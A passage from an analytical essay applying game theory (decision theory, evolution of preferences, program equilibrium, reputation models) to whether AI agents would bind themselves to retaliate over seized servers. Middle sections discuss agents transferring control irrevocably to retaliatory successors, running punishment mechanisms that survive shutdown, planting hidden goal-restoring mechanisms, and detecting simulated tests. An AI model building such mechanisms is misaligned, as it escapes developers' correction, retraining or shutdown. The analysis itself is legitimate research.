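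Gauthier made an exception for threats that belong to a policy, such as a firm's policy of retaliating against competitors that cut prices. Suppose an agent adopts a policy of retaliating against ten rivals that would otherwise seize its servers, and nine of them stay away. If it punishes the tenth, its total payoff is 93, compared with 60 if it had never adopted the policy, so punishing is rational by his test. But the policy can't include what he calls an apocalyptic threat. If the tenth retaliation left the agent with −100, its total would be −10, so it would refuse to retaliate. Knowing this in advance, it could not sincerely make the threat.

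Decision theories developed since then differ on what the agent should do at that moment. Under causal decision theory, the standard view, an agent should compare the effects of its available acts. Retaliating after a seizure can't cause the rival to have stayed away, so the agent should take 6 instead of 3 unless retaliation would influence someone's later behaviour. The theory also implies that the agent should have installed a device before the seizure, since doing that could have influenced the rival.

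Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. Under this theory, an agent follows whichever policy would have looked best before it knew what its rival would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure matters, including in a rival's prediction of what the agent will do. On either theory, retaliation can be right even after deterrence has failed, because a policy of retaliating might have deterred the rival.

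The accuracy of the rival's predictions determines which policy has the higher average payoff. Suppose the rival has probability *r* of correctly predicting the agent's response, and seizes the servers whenever it predicts that the agent will let the seizure pass. An agent with a policy of retaliating gets 10 when the rival predicts correctly and 3 when it doesn't, an average of 3 + 7*r*. An agent with a policy of letting seizures pass gets 6 when the rival predicts correctly and 10 when it mistakenly stays away, an average of 10 − 4*r*. The policy of retaliating has the higher average when *r* exceeds 7/11, or about 64 per cent. Below that accuracy, or against a rival that seizes servers without considering the agent's response, the agent should let the seizure pass under all these theories.

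The views also differ over ruinous threats:

| Guide to action | One isolated threat that failed | A failure within a successful policy | A failed threat that is ruinous to carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Let it pass | Let it pass | Let it pass |
| Gauthier in 1994 | Let it pass | Retaliate | Let it pass |
| Updateless decision theory | Retaliate, if the policy was best beforehand | Retaliate, if the policy was best beforehand | Retaliate, if the policy was best beforehand |

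Suppose the rival is certain to seize the servers from an agent that lets seizures pass, and that retaliation would leave the agent with −100. If the threat fails with probability *f*, a policy of retaliating averages 10 − 110*f*. This exceeds the 6 from letting seizures pass as long as *f* is below about 3.6 per cent. Below that limit, an updateless agent would retaliate if the threat failed, even though this would ruin it. Gauthier considered a similar rule and rejected it because the agent would be following a course it could see was leading to disaster.

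An updateless agent does not need to bind itself, since it already acts on the best policy. Premise 3 therefore describes a difficulty for causal agents, and a causal agent with foresight would want to remove that difficulty. It would gain by making itself act like an updateless agent towards any rival that inspected it after the change, but it would see no benefit in changing how it acts towards a rival that had already made its prediction.

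### Changing what the agent wants

People may have evolved a partial solution. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank described a man with a $200 briefcase that a thief wants. Taking the thief to court would lose the owner $300 in earnings, so the thief will steal the briefcase if he expects the owner to compare the two sums, but not if he expects him to be angry enough to go to court anyway. On Frank's account, anger makes people seek revenge even when they lose more than they gain by it, and others leave them alone because they can see this about them.

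An angry person wants to retaliate, and so has a motive that a bare resolution does not provide. Lewis considered whether such a desire undermines his position. An intention seems to consist of beliefs and desires, so an agent that implants in itself an intention to retaliate must implant a desire to retaliate, which retaliation would then satisfy. Lewis replied that if this desire clashed with everything else the agent wanted, retaliation would be rational only in a minimal sense.

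MacIntosh replied that the agent should revise all its preferences together. It could come to prefer, for instance, as little harm as possible unless someone attacks it, and retaliation above all else if someone does. Retaliating would then be the best act by its preferences as a whole. On this view, the agent never acts against its preferences, because it uses the old ones to choose new ones and then acts on the new ones.

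This also answers an objection that MacIntosh credits to Mark Vorobej. The objection is that the most useful disposition is retaliatory before an attack but peaceful after one, so an agent that chooses dispositions for their usefulness should switch after an attack and will not retaliate. MacIntosh thought the objection defeated Gauthier's version, in which the agent's preferences stay the same, but not a version in which they change.

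In the seizure game, an agent with its original payoffs and a policy of retaliating gains 3 units by dropping the policy once a seizure has happened. If the agent also values the rival's loss at 4 units, retaliating is worth 7 units to it and letting the seizure pass is worth 6. Dropping its preference for the rival's loss would lead it to let the seizure pass, which it currently likes less, so it has no reason to drop the preference.

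That protection has limits. MacIntosh imagines a stranger who offers to carry out the retaliation on the agent's behalf if the agent becomes a pacifist. An agent that wanted the punishment more than anything else would accept, giving up its desire for revenge in order to satisfy it.

### How an AI agent could bind itself

An AI agent may be able to change its preferences far more directly than a person can, by rewriting its utility function as Miller and colleagues propose. But if its developer controls the parameters that determine its behaviour, the agent can't edit them without help, and the developer can reverse any change by retraining the agent or restoring an earlier copy.

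Instead of editing itself, the agent could design a successor that is disposed to retaliate, and hand its own servers over to that successor. The successor would play the same role as Kavka's altered future self, but as a separate machine. The transfer has to be final, because an agent that can take the servers back can also stop the successor from retaliating. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a cooperative version. Two superintelligent systems supervise the construction of a third that both trust, and hand power over to it in small steps until it can carry out their agreement.

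An agent could also publish its code. In tournaments that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, programs that could read each other's code played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even if their programmers wrote them in different languages. The result is about cooperation, but a program could condition punishment on its opponent's code in the same way. But publishing code does not bind an agent that can later run different code.

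Having a separate mechanism carry out the threat requires the least change to the agent. A program on someone else's hardware could sabotage the rival whenever it detected a seizure, and would still work if the rival shut the agent down. States have considered automating nuclear retaliation for similar reasons. The mechanism doesn't need the agent's goals or judgement, so it will also punish when the agent would have noticed a mistake.

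### Whether the agent could unbind itself

An agent that can rewrite its goals once can presumably do it again. If it now wants to retaliate, it has no wish to undo the change, but its former self may have planted a hidden mechanism, such as a virus, that later restores the old utility function. Miller and colleagues warn about such mechanisms, and their paper opens with a story in which a reformed paperclip maximiser fears that it planted one and then falsified its own memories. It briefly considers destroying itself to prevent a relapse, but decides that a relapse is too unlikely to justify this.

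A hidden mechanism would serve a threat best if it restored the agent's old goals only after a seizure. The agent would deter rivals as a vengeful agent does, but would not retaliate if deterrence failed. Suppose an apparently binding change deters 90 per cent of the rivals that would otherwise seize the agent's servers. If the change is genuine, the agent averages 9.3 against these rivals. With a hidden mechanism that nobody finds, it averages 9.6, because it gets 6 instead of 3 when deterrence fails. If rivals find the mechanism, they all seize the servers and the agent gets 6. The mechanism is worth building only if the chance of discovery is below about 8 per cent.

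So an agent whose threats usually work has little to gain by cheating if rivals inspect it reasonably well. Cheating is more tempting when threats often fail. If the change deterred only half of the rivals, the hidden mechanism would be worth building at any chance of discovery below 75 per cent. Miller and colleagues expect many kinds of AGI to converge on guarding against reversion and making their changes credible to others. Both would be useful to an agent whether it had bound itself to punish or to cooperate.

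Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a bargain with a young AI would hold once it had become superintelligent. They argue that humans have a general distaste for cheating because keeping promises helps when a reputation is at stake, and evolution could not easily produce people who kept promises only in those cases. They think training is unlikely to give AI systems the same distaste. A superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep its word to humans who could no longer punish it. Yudkowsky and Soares cautiously compare this to adults who feel no obligation to keep promises they made at the age of four.

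Their argument is about promises, but much of it also applies to threats. Vengefulness looks like the same kind of shortcut as honour, and Frank's account of anger gives no reason to expect it in a mind with a different history. A young AI's threat to punish its makers once it is superintelligent would be hard to believe, because by then it could protect itself without using resources to avenge old grievances. The argument is weaker for a threat that the agent would carry out next week, before it had changed much, or for one that a separate mechanism would carry out.

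Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an AI system could bind itself, humans would be unable to tell a lasting commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. Superintelligent systems that understood each other's minds, they argue, could make commitments that held. Premise 4 can therefore be true of an agent without benefiting it, if those around it can't read its mind.

### Revenge or a binding rule

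Even a stable taste for revenge can fail to protect the servers if the rival can bargain after seizing them. Suppose again that the agent values punishing the rival at 4 units. The rival seizes the servers and then offers to return slightly more than 1 unit's worth if the agent will leave it alone. The agent would get a little over 7 units by accepting and exactly 7 by retaliating, so it accepts, and the rival keeps almost 3. A taste for revenge worth just over 3 units makes retaliation credible, but the agent would have to value punishment at 7 units to make the rival return everything.

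Above 7, however, the agent would rather be robbed and take revenge than be left alone, and would have a reason to provoke seizures. It could avoid this by giving itself an aversion instead, to any outcome in which a seizure goes unpunished and the rival keeps part of what it took. The table compares the two changes when each has a strength of 8 units:

| What happens | Original payoff | With a taste for revenge | With an aversion to unpunished seizures |
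|---|---|---|---|
| The rival leaves the servers alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The agent lets a seizure pass | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| The agent retaliates | 3 | 11 | 3 |

After a seizure, both agents would retaliate and neither would want to change back, but only the vengeful one would welcome the seizure. The other follows a rule out of aversion and doesn't enjoy the rival's loss, so it would still most prefer to be left alone. It would settle only for the full return of what was seized.

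An agent that can foresee all this has little reason to make itself vengeful. Neither an updateless agent nor one with a reliable external mechanism needs to change its goals to commit to a costly threat. Other agents may have to, but an aversion to leaving seizures of their resources unpunished would serve most final goals better than a desire to see offenders suffer. Spite is more likely to come from training that happened to reward it than from an agent's own choice.

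## Whether other agents can see the disposition

Binding itself to retaliate protects an agent only if other agents can detect the disposition, which is premise 5. A rival that thinks the agent won't retaliate will seize its servers anyway. Rivals don't have to detect the disposition perfectly, though. Economists who study how preferences evolve have worked out how much visibility is enough in various games.

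### How preferences spread

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the usual method, the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992. Individuals in these models act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. For example, an individual might want revenge, but its success depends only on the servers it keeps. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (1995), Güth used the method to explain why individuals retaliate when it is too late to prevent the damage. He found that mutants with an incentive to retaliate were more successful.

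The approach doesn't depend on biological reproduction, because preferences can also spread when others imitate successful individuals or when successful individuals take part in more interactions. Preferences could spread among AI agents in a similar way if developers copied the designs that earned the most.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) analysed a very general version, in which members of one large population meet at random to play a symmetric two-player game, and any preferences over the outcomes can arise. They proved that if players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other outcome gives the players a higher average material payoff. If players can't see them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, and every strict equilibrium, in which a player would do worse by changing its strategy, is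 stable.

Visible preferences lead to efficiency through a mechanism called the secret handshake, which *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* traces to a 1990 paper by Arthur Robson. In an inefficient population, mutants can treat ordinary members as everyone else does, but cooperate when they recognise each other. They spread because they do as well as everyone else when they meet ordinary members and better when they meet each other.

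These results apply to the seizure game if each agent is the owner of the servers half the time and the rival half the time. Each agent then averages 5 if everyone leaves servers alone. It also averages 5 if everyone seizes servers and nobody retaliates, because a seizure only moves 4 units from one agent to another. If everyone seizes and retaliates, it averages −1. Visible preferences therefore rule out a population where everyone seizes and retaliates, but they don't favour deterrence over tolerating seizures. With hidden preferences, deterrence and tolerated seizure are both Nash equilibria, but only tolerated seizure is strict. An owner whose servers nobody seizes gets 10 whether or not it would have retaliated, so passive agents can gradually become more common in a population of retaliators.

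Owners and rivals may also belong to separate populations, such as two companies' products. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) reports that whether visible preferences are stable then depends heavily on the number of populations and on how stability is defined.

### Small biases and large ones

A more general result seems to support the case for convergence. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of the bias benefits a player whose opponents can see it. A slight bias shifts the player's choice slightly away from its best act, which barely reduces its payoff. Opponents who see the bias change their own behaviour, and this usually affects the player's payoff more.

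The proof requires actions that vary continuously, such as how much to invest, and equilibria in which nobody randomises, but the choices in the seizure game are all or nothing. An agent that values the rival's loss at 1 or 2 units still does not retaliate, so a small taste for revenge neither helps nor harms it.

The theorem also does not imply that the useful bias will be spite. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) analyze a game in which a player that chooses activity *x*, against an opponent that chooses *y*, gets *x*(α − *by* − *x*), where α sets the return on activity and *b* measures how much the opponent's activity hurts. The population converges on players that give their opponent's payoff a weight of −*b*/(2 + *b*). If *b* is 0.3, each player values a unit of its opponent's loss at about 0.13 units of its own payoff. If *b* is −0.3, activity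 helps the other side, and the population converges on altruists that give their opponent's payoff a weight of about 0.18.

In the spiteful case, everyone ends up about 0.6 per cent worse off than if all had been selfish. This is compatible with the efficiency result, because each player in this example has one fixed weight for everybody, so no mutant can be kind to its own type and selfish towards the rest. The spite is also unconditional, so it isn't a disposition to punish wrongdoers.

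When players see each other's preferences in only some encounters, the bias shrinks. Heifetz and colleagues show this for players who overestimate the return α. With *b* at 0.5, the population settles on an overestimate of 5.3 per cent if preferences are always visible, 2.6 per cent if they are visible half the time, and 0.5 per cent if they are visible one time in ten. In games like this, low visibility still supports a small bias. Retaliation in the seizure game doesn't come in small amounts, so low visibility may not support it at all.

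### The seizure game with partly visible types

Let *p* now be the probability that a rival sees whether the agent it has met is retaliatory or passive. A rival that can't see this relies on the share of retaliators in the population, and seizes the servers if that share is below 4/9.

When retaliators are rare, they deter only the rivals that see their disposition. As before, a retaliator has to deter more than 3/7 of would-be seizers to do better than a passive agent, so rare retaliators do better only if *p* exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If *p* is 20 per cent, a retaliator averages 4.4 and a passive agent gets 6, so the disposition dies out.

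Once retaliators make up more than 4/9 of the population, rivals that can't see types leave everyone alone. Retaliators then always get 10. Passive agents get 10 from rivals that can't see types and 6 from those that can, which averages 10 − 4*p*. Retaliators therefore do better at any *p* above zero, and so stay common. With *p* at 20 per cent, for example, passive agents average 9.2.

For any *p* between zero and 3/7, a population can end up with only passive agents or only retaliators, depending on its initial mix. If most of the first AI agents to deal with each other are passive, a lone retaliator will do badly, even though a population of retaliators would have been just as stable. This counts against calling retaliation convergent in these conditions, since agents with the same abilities and kinds of goals could settle on either disposition.

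Retaliators need somewhat more visibility if rivals make mistakes. Suppose that 5 per cent of the time a rival seizes servers it meant to leave alone. Each accident leaves a retaliator with 3 and a passive agent with 6. Retaliators then persist only if *p* is above about 4 per cent. If rivals make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, *p* has to be above about 8 per cent.

### When rivals misread each other

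So far, a rival has either seen the agent's type perfectly or seen nothing. A rival that always sees something but sometimes misreads it may be more realistic. The difference matters in the general theory too. Dekel and colleagues found that some inefficient equilibria that are stable when preferences are hidden can become unstable if players see each other's preferences perfectly on even a tiny fraction of occasions. But Pardo (2017) showed in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that all strict equilibria remain stable if what players see is almost uninformative, however often they see it.

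In the seizure game, misreadings hurt retaliators most when retaliators are rare. Suppose rivals read types correctly 90 per cent of the time, and 10 agents in 1,000 are retaliators. Nine of the 10 will look retaliatory, but so will 99 of the 990 passive agents. Only about 8 per cent of the agents that look retaliatory are retaliators, so rivals seize servers from all of these agents. With retaliators this rare, rivals would be deterred only if they misread fewer than about 1.2 per cent of agents.

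With 90 per cent accuracy, the outcome depends on the share of retaliators as follows:

| Share of retaliators | What rivals do | Retaliator's average payoff | Passive agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8% | Seize from everyone | 3 | 6 |
| 8% to 88% | Seize only from agents that look passive | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| Above 88% | Leave everyone alone | 10 | 10 |

When more than 88 per cent of agents are retaliators, an agent that looks passive is so likely to be a retaliator that rivals don't risk seizing anything from it. Passive agents then do as well as retaliators, and better whenever a rival seizes something by accident, so their numbers grow until the share of retaliators falls back to about 88 per cent. In the long run, the population has either no retaliators or a large majority of retaliators and some passive agents.

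In *Equilibrium vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2009) found a similar pair of outcomes in a trust game. One player can walk away, which leaves both with 0, or trust the other. If the other cooperates, both get 1. If it betrays the first player, it gets 2 and the first player gets −1, but a vengeful victim will then give up some of its own payoff to harm the traitor. Players sometimes act by mistake and sometimes misjudge how vengeful their partners are. In one long-run equilibrium, only non-vengeful players survive and nobody gains from trust. In the other, vengeful and non-vengeful players both survive, and both benefit.

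The trust game also shows why vengefulness may never develop. Suppose an avenger loses 0.2 for each unit of harm it inflicts. If it is willing to give up only 0.1, it can take 0.5 from a traitor. The traitor keeps 1.5, which is still more than it would have got by cooperating, so the avenger has lost 0.1 without deterring betrayal. Betrayal stops being worthwhile only when the avenger is willing to give up more than 0.2. *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* (Friedman and Singh, 2004) calls this the threshold problem and argues that interactions in small groups can overcome it. An AI agent that can rewrite its goals could skip the levels of vengefulness that are too weak to deter betrayal, but training that changes an agent in small steps might get stuck at them.

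Selection might also favour something other than vengeance. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out that if agents can commit to an action regardless of their beliefs about the other player, caring about the other's payoff is no longer the only stable strategy. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that when agents can choose their partners but can't see those partners' preferences, the preferences with a lasting advantage combine efficiency with parochialism, a kind of selfishness on behalf of one's group.

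### Bluffing

If looking retaliatory is enough to deter rivals, an agent would do best to look retaliatory but not retaliate after a seizure. Friedman and Singh call this the mimicry problem. Rivals will leave agents that look retaliatory alone as long as at least 4/9 of them are genuine, so more than half could be bluffers. Bluffers and genuine retaliators both get a payoff of 10 while the appearance deters rivals, but after an accidental seizure a bluffer gets 6 and a retaliator gets 3. Bluffers therefore multiply until the appearance no longer deters anyone.

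A fairly small loss from bluffing is enough to prevent this. If rivals seize by accident 5 per cent of the time, a genuine retaliator loses an average of 0.15 units per encounter by retaliating, so bluffers do worse than genuine retaliators if they lose more than that by keeping up the appearance. If accidents happen 20 per cent of the time, bluffers have to lose more than 0.6 units.

Robert Frank thought that human emotions solved this problem, because people can't easily suppress automatic reactions such as the blush that follows a lie. As Heifetz and colleagues summarise his argument, someone who could consciously control these reactions could lie more safely, but would react more slowly to predators and enemies.

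In their model of such signals, a player's payoff falls by *c* times the square of the gap between its real bias and its apparent one. The population converges on players who exaggerate, looking 25 per cent more biased than they are if *c* is 1 and twice as biased if *c* is 0.25. Opponents allow for the exaggeration, so they still learn something from the signal. They would ignore it if faking did not reduce a player's payoff.

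Announcing that it will retaliate takes an AI agent almost no effort, and software lacks the involuntary signals, such as blushing, that can reveal whether a person is sincere. To convince a rival, the agent needs to show evidence that is harder to fake, most obviously its code.

### Reading an agent's code

Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself makes cooperation an equilibrium, because it defects against any other program. FairBot, described earlier, also makes cooperation an equilibrium but doesn't require identical code.

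Adam Kalai and colleagues (2010) studied conditional commitments, in which what a player binds itself to do depends on what the other has bound itself to do. As Clifton summarises their result in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, players who know each other's payoffs and can randomise together can use these commitments to reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone.

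In the seizure game, the agent can guarantee itself 6 by never retaliating, and the rival can guarantee itself 0 by staying away. Conditional commitments can therefore support any division from 10 for the agent and 0 for the rival to 6 for the agent and 4 for the rival. The two could agree to toss a coin for the disputed servers, which would give them averages of 8 and 2. But the theorem gives no reason to expect a division near the agent's end of the range. Readable code also lets the rival make a credible commitment, by submitting a program that seizes the servers whatever the agent's program says. The agent's best reply to that program is to allow the seizure.

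Showing its code can also be dangerous for an agent, because a rival might find weaknesses in it. Clifton suggests that two agents could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the agents need to reach a bargain. Miller and colleagues propose that a community of agents could submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions.

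While retaliators are rare, one that rivals can't recognise gets a payoff of 3, and one that can prove its type gets 10. If proof were easy to provide, every retaliator would therefore offer it, and rivals could assume that an agent without proof was passive. Economists call this process unravelling. It stops working once retaliators are common, because rivals then leave agents without proof alone. No agent then has a reason to offer proof, so passive agents can multiply without rivals noticing.

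Proving how a neural network will behave is much harder than proving how a short program will. The network's behaviour depends on an enormous number of numerical weights, and no line of code specifies when it will retaliate. A rival with a copy of the weights could run the copy, stage a seizure of its servers and see whether it retaliated. But simulated retaliation uses up no real servers, so a bluffer that recognised the simulation would retaliate every time. The test is useful only if the copy can't tell a staged seizure from a real one and the rival knows that the same weights control the real servers.

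Clifton expects some of these difficulties to be worst early on. Agents may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine each other's workings or design more transparent successors, and an agent that stopped to build such a successor might fall behind its competitors. Other difficulties could be permanent. Agents may have no way to find out how willing a very complex agent is to fight except by simulating it in many situations, which would take a lot of computing power.

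An agent's developers can see its disposition much more easily than its rivals can. They have its weights, its training data and records of what it has done, while a rival may have little more than the agent's own claims. Rivals can also learn from an agent's past conduct if they meet it often enough. The disposition could therefore be visible mainly to people who can retrain the agent or switch it off, rather than to the rivals it was supposed to deter.

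### When rivals do not react

Even rivals who could find out how vengeful an agent is may not change their behaviour much. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton consider whether training an AI system to be less spiteful would lead competitors to offer it worse deals. They expect the effect to be fairly small, because other agents may know little about what shapes the system's preferences, or may have made commitments that don't depend on those preferences.

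If that is right, making a system more spiteful won't protect it much either. Suppose an agent goes from never retaliating to always retaliating, but its rivals' estimate of the probability that it will retaliate rises only from 10 to 30 per cent. That is still below the 44 per cent needed to deter them, so they go on seizing its servers, and the agent now gets 3 each time instead of 6. Macé and colleagues offer no measurements, and how well rivals can see the disposition presumably depends on the kind of rival. But their two reasons seem plausible for agents that are built by different companies and seldom meet.

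They also list ways training could produce spite, including its usefulness as a commitment device. Spite is useful in this way only if the other agents in training respond to it, as they might if they trained together for a long time and adapted to each other. An agent could acquire a desire for revenge during such training and keep it after deployment among strangers who couldn't see it. The desire would then do nothing to deter seizures, but the agent would still retaliate when they happened.

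## Reputation and patience as substitutes for a fixed disposition

Rivals that can't inspect an agent may still know how it responded the last time someone stole from it. An agent that plans ahead can therefore punish a rival for seizing its servers in order to deter others who hear of it. It doesn't need to want revenge or to have committed itself to retaliating. Economists have worked out when this strategy is worthwhile, mostly by studying firms that start price wars to scare away competitors.

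### An endless supply of rivals

Suppose the agent plays the seizure game against an endless series of new rivals, each of whom knows everything that happened before. As in Saklakov's takeover model, the agent discounts later payoffs. Its discount factor from one encounter to the next, δ, is lower if encounters are far apart or might stop.

If punishing one seizure deters all later rivals, and letting one pass invites them all, then punishing loses the agent 3 units now and gains it 4 in every later encounter. The later gains are worth 4δ/(1 − δ) today, which is at least 3 when δ is at least 3/7, or about 0.43. An agent would be patient enough even if each encounter had a 50 per cent chance of being the last.

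Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982) shows that a condition of this kind makes a firm's threat to fight competitors credible at every stage. After a seizure, the agent does better by punishing, because letting the seizure pass would ruin its record.

Deterrence will rarely be so complete. If a record of punishment deters only a share *s* of later rivals, and the agent has to punish the rest, the discount factor must be at least 3/(7*s*). The minimum is about 0.54 if the record deters 80 per cent of them and 0.86 if it deters half. If it deters fewer than 43 per cent, no amount of patience is enough.

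The same game has other equilibria. If every rival expects the agent to let seizures pass whatever its record, punishing gains it nothing, so it lets them pass, as the rivals expected. Milgrom and Roberts point out uncountably many more equilibria, including some in which the firm fights every competitor except those that arrive at fixed intervals. This is an instance of the folk theorem, which holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoff above the minimum that the others can hold them to. Manea's *Reputation* gives a version for one long-lived player facing a series of short-lived ones. In the seizure game, it allows a patient agent any average payoff between 6 and 10. Whether a patient agent retaliates therefore also depends on what its rivals already expect.

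### The chain-store paradox

The calculation fails if everyone knows which rival will be the last. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in several towns and one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, and the chain responds to each entry by sharing the market or starting a price war that hurts both sides. It seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few entrants to discourage the rest.

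But the last competitor knows that the chain will share the market, because there are no later competitors to deter, so it enters. The next-to-last competitor knows that fighting it wouldn't deter the last one, so the chain has no reason to fight it either, and it enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier competitor, back to the first town. In the seizure game with 100 rivals, all 100 seize servers, and the agent never retaliates.

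Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, explains why economists call this a paradox. If a chain has fought the first 100 entrants, the theory still implies that the next one should expect no fight, although that prediction has just failed 100 times. Milgrom and Roberts trace the problem to the assumption that the chain's payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Under that assumption, entrants learn nothing from the chain's past behaviour.

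### How a small doubt restores deterrence

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) relaxed that assumption. In its model, the chain's competitors think there is a small probability that the chain likes to fight. In the seizure game, this means that rivals put some probability on the agent being a committed retaliator, even though it may be an ordinary agent with the original payoffs.

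With two rivals left, the last rival will stay away only if it thinks the probability that the agent is a committed retaliator is at least 4/9 (about 44 per cent), since an ordinary agent would not retaliate against the final seizure. Suppose the last rival puts that probability at 10 per cent when the next-to-last rival seizes some servers. If ordinary agents always retaliated at this point, the last rival would learn nothing from retaliation, and an ordinary agent would lose 3 units for no gain. But an ordinary agent would gain by retaliating if ordinary agents were expected never to do so, because the last rival would take retaliation as proof of commitment. In equilibrium, an ordinary agent retaliates about 14 per cent of the time, which is just rare enough for retaliation to raise the last rival's estimate from 10 to 44 per cent.

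Counting both types, the next-to-last rival then faces a 22.5 per cent chance of retaliation, so it seizes. To deter it, the initial belief would have to be 4/9 × 4/9, or about 20 per cent. Each additional rival multiplies the required belief by 4/9 again:

| Rivals left, counting the one now deciding | Belief in a committed retaliator that deters it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 8.8% |
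| 4 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.03% |

With 1,000 rivals and a belief of one in a thousand, the first 992 stay away, and only the last eight might seize anything. If the belief were exactly zero, all 1,000 would seize. The agent still needs some patience. Kreps and Wilson give a minimum discount factor, which is again 3/7 for these payoffs. Below it, an ordinary agent gives way at the first seizure.

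Milgrom and Roberts reached much the same result by assuming that competitors suspect the firm may be following a fixed rule. In one of their examples, the competitors have fairly good alternatives elsewhere and believe there is a one-in-a-million chance that the firm follows such a rule. A firm that always fights will then never have to fight more than nine of them, however many markets it serves.

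Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that deterrence can survive even when every rival knows the agent has ordinary payoffs, provided they are unsure whether the others know it. Each rival then expects the agent to retaliate to impress others that may be less well informed.

A committed retaliator gains by publishing its code, but an ordinary agent that did so would remove its rivals' doubt about whether it will retaliate, which is what protects it. With a known last rival, it would then lose servers every time. A real disposition to retaliate is therefore more useful to an agent that others can easily read than to one they can't.

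### What patience guarantees

In Kreps and Wilson's model, rivals consider only two types of agent, but *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) allows for many. It proves that if rivals give some positive probability to a type that always takes the action the long-run player would most like to commit to, a patient enough long-run player gets nearly the payoff of that commitment in every Nash equilibrium. In the seizure game, the commitment payoff is 10.

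The proof limits how many times retaliation can surprise rivals. A rival seizes servers only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is at most 4/9. If the agent then retaliates, the probability that rivals assign to its being a committed retaliator rises by a factor of at least 9/4, by Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability given new evidence). Starting from 1 per cent, this probability can rise that way at most five times, because a sixth increase would take it above 100 per cent. An agent that always retaliates therefore faces at most five seizures, however many rivals it meets.

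In the worst case, these all come at the start. The agent then gets 3 in each of the first five encounters and 10 in all later ones, which is better than getting 6 every time if its discount factor is above about 0.84. With a discount factor of 0.99, its discounted average is at least about 9.66.

Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs modifying when players move in turn, because rivals may never see how the lasting player would have responded. This matters little in the seizure game, because a rival that stays away without learning how the agent would respond still leaves the agent with its 10.

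The guarantee depends on what rivals suspect. Wolitzky notes that a small chance that the incumbent always gives way would change nothing, and Kreps and Wilson suspected that a modeler could get almost any result by choosing the initial doubt cleverly. Game theory doesn't determine which doubts people or AI systems will have. If people are completely certain that AI systems are docile, an agent can't build a reputation with them in this way, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

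### Retaliating without a taste for revenge

These results weaken premise 3, because an ordinary agent with a long future can make rivals believe its threats without any special disposition to carry them out. Many agents with different goals could then retaliate in public although none values revenge.

Agents with long careers would also have less reason to acquire a taste for retaliation. In the example with 1,000 rivals and a belief of one in a thousand, an ordinary agent expects a total of 9,968. If it could give itself a disposition to retaliate and prove this to everyone, it would get 10,000, a gain of only about 0.3 per cent. With five rivals and the same belief, an ordinary agent expects 30 and a proven retaliator gets 50, so the disposition makes a much larger proportional difference to agents with short careers.

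The case for convergence is therefore stronger for retaliatory conduct than for a retaliatory disposition. An observer who sees an agent punish every thief can't tell whether it has a fixed disposition to retaliate or is protecting its future interests. Wolitzky similarly notes that Levine and Fudenberg's theorem requires rivals to become convinced that the player will keep acting as it has, not that it is truly committed. The difference would show only when the agent expected no further encounters or thought nobody was watching.

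Ordinary agents depend on it being possible that an agent is a committed retaliator, at least when there is a known last rival. If rivals became sure that no AI agent was ever a committed retaliator, and sure that everyone else was sure, imitating one would stop working.

### Where reputation gives out

An agent in a one-time encounter has no later gains to make up for what it loses by retaliating. This may be true of an agent fighting over everything it has, or one that its operators will shut down tomorrow. Reputation is therefore least useful in the high-stakes conflicts that people worry about most.

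Even an agent that expects many encounters may not have time to build a reputation. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games in which the players' own actions can permanently end the relationship before a reputation has formed. Suppose that an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 needs five punishments to convince its rivals, and that each one might provoke a response that destroys it, after which it gets nothing. If the risk is more than about 9 per cent per punishment, the agent does better never to punish a seizure.

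Rivals also have to know what the agent was responding to. In Luo and Wolitzky's *Marginal Reputation* (2024), outsiders see the lasting player's actions but not the private signals that prompted them. If one rival in ten seizes servers, an agent that sabotages exactly those rivals may have the same public record as one that sabotages one rival in ten at random, but only the first gives rivals a reason not to seize servers. Luo and Wolitzky show that the lasting player can get the payoff it would get by committing to its best strategy, under conditions that rule out this kind of confusion. An agent would therefore benefit from publishing evidence of each seizure along with its response.

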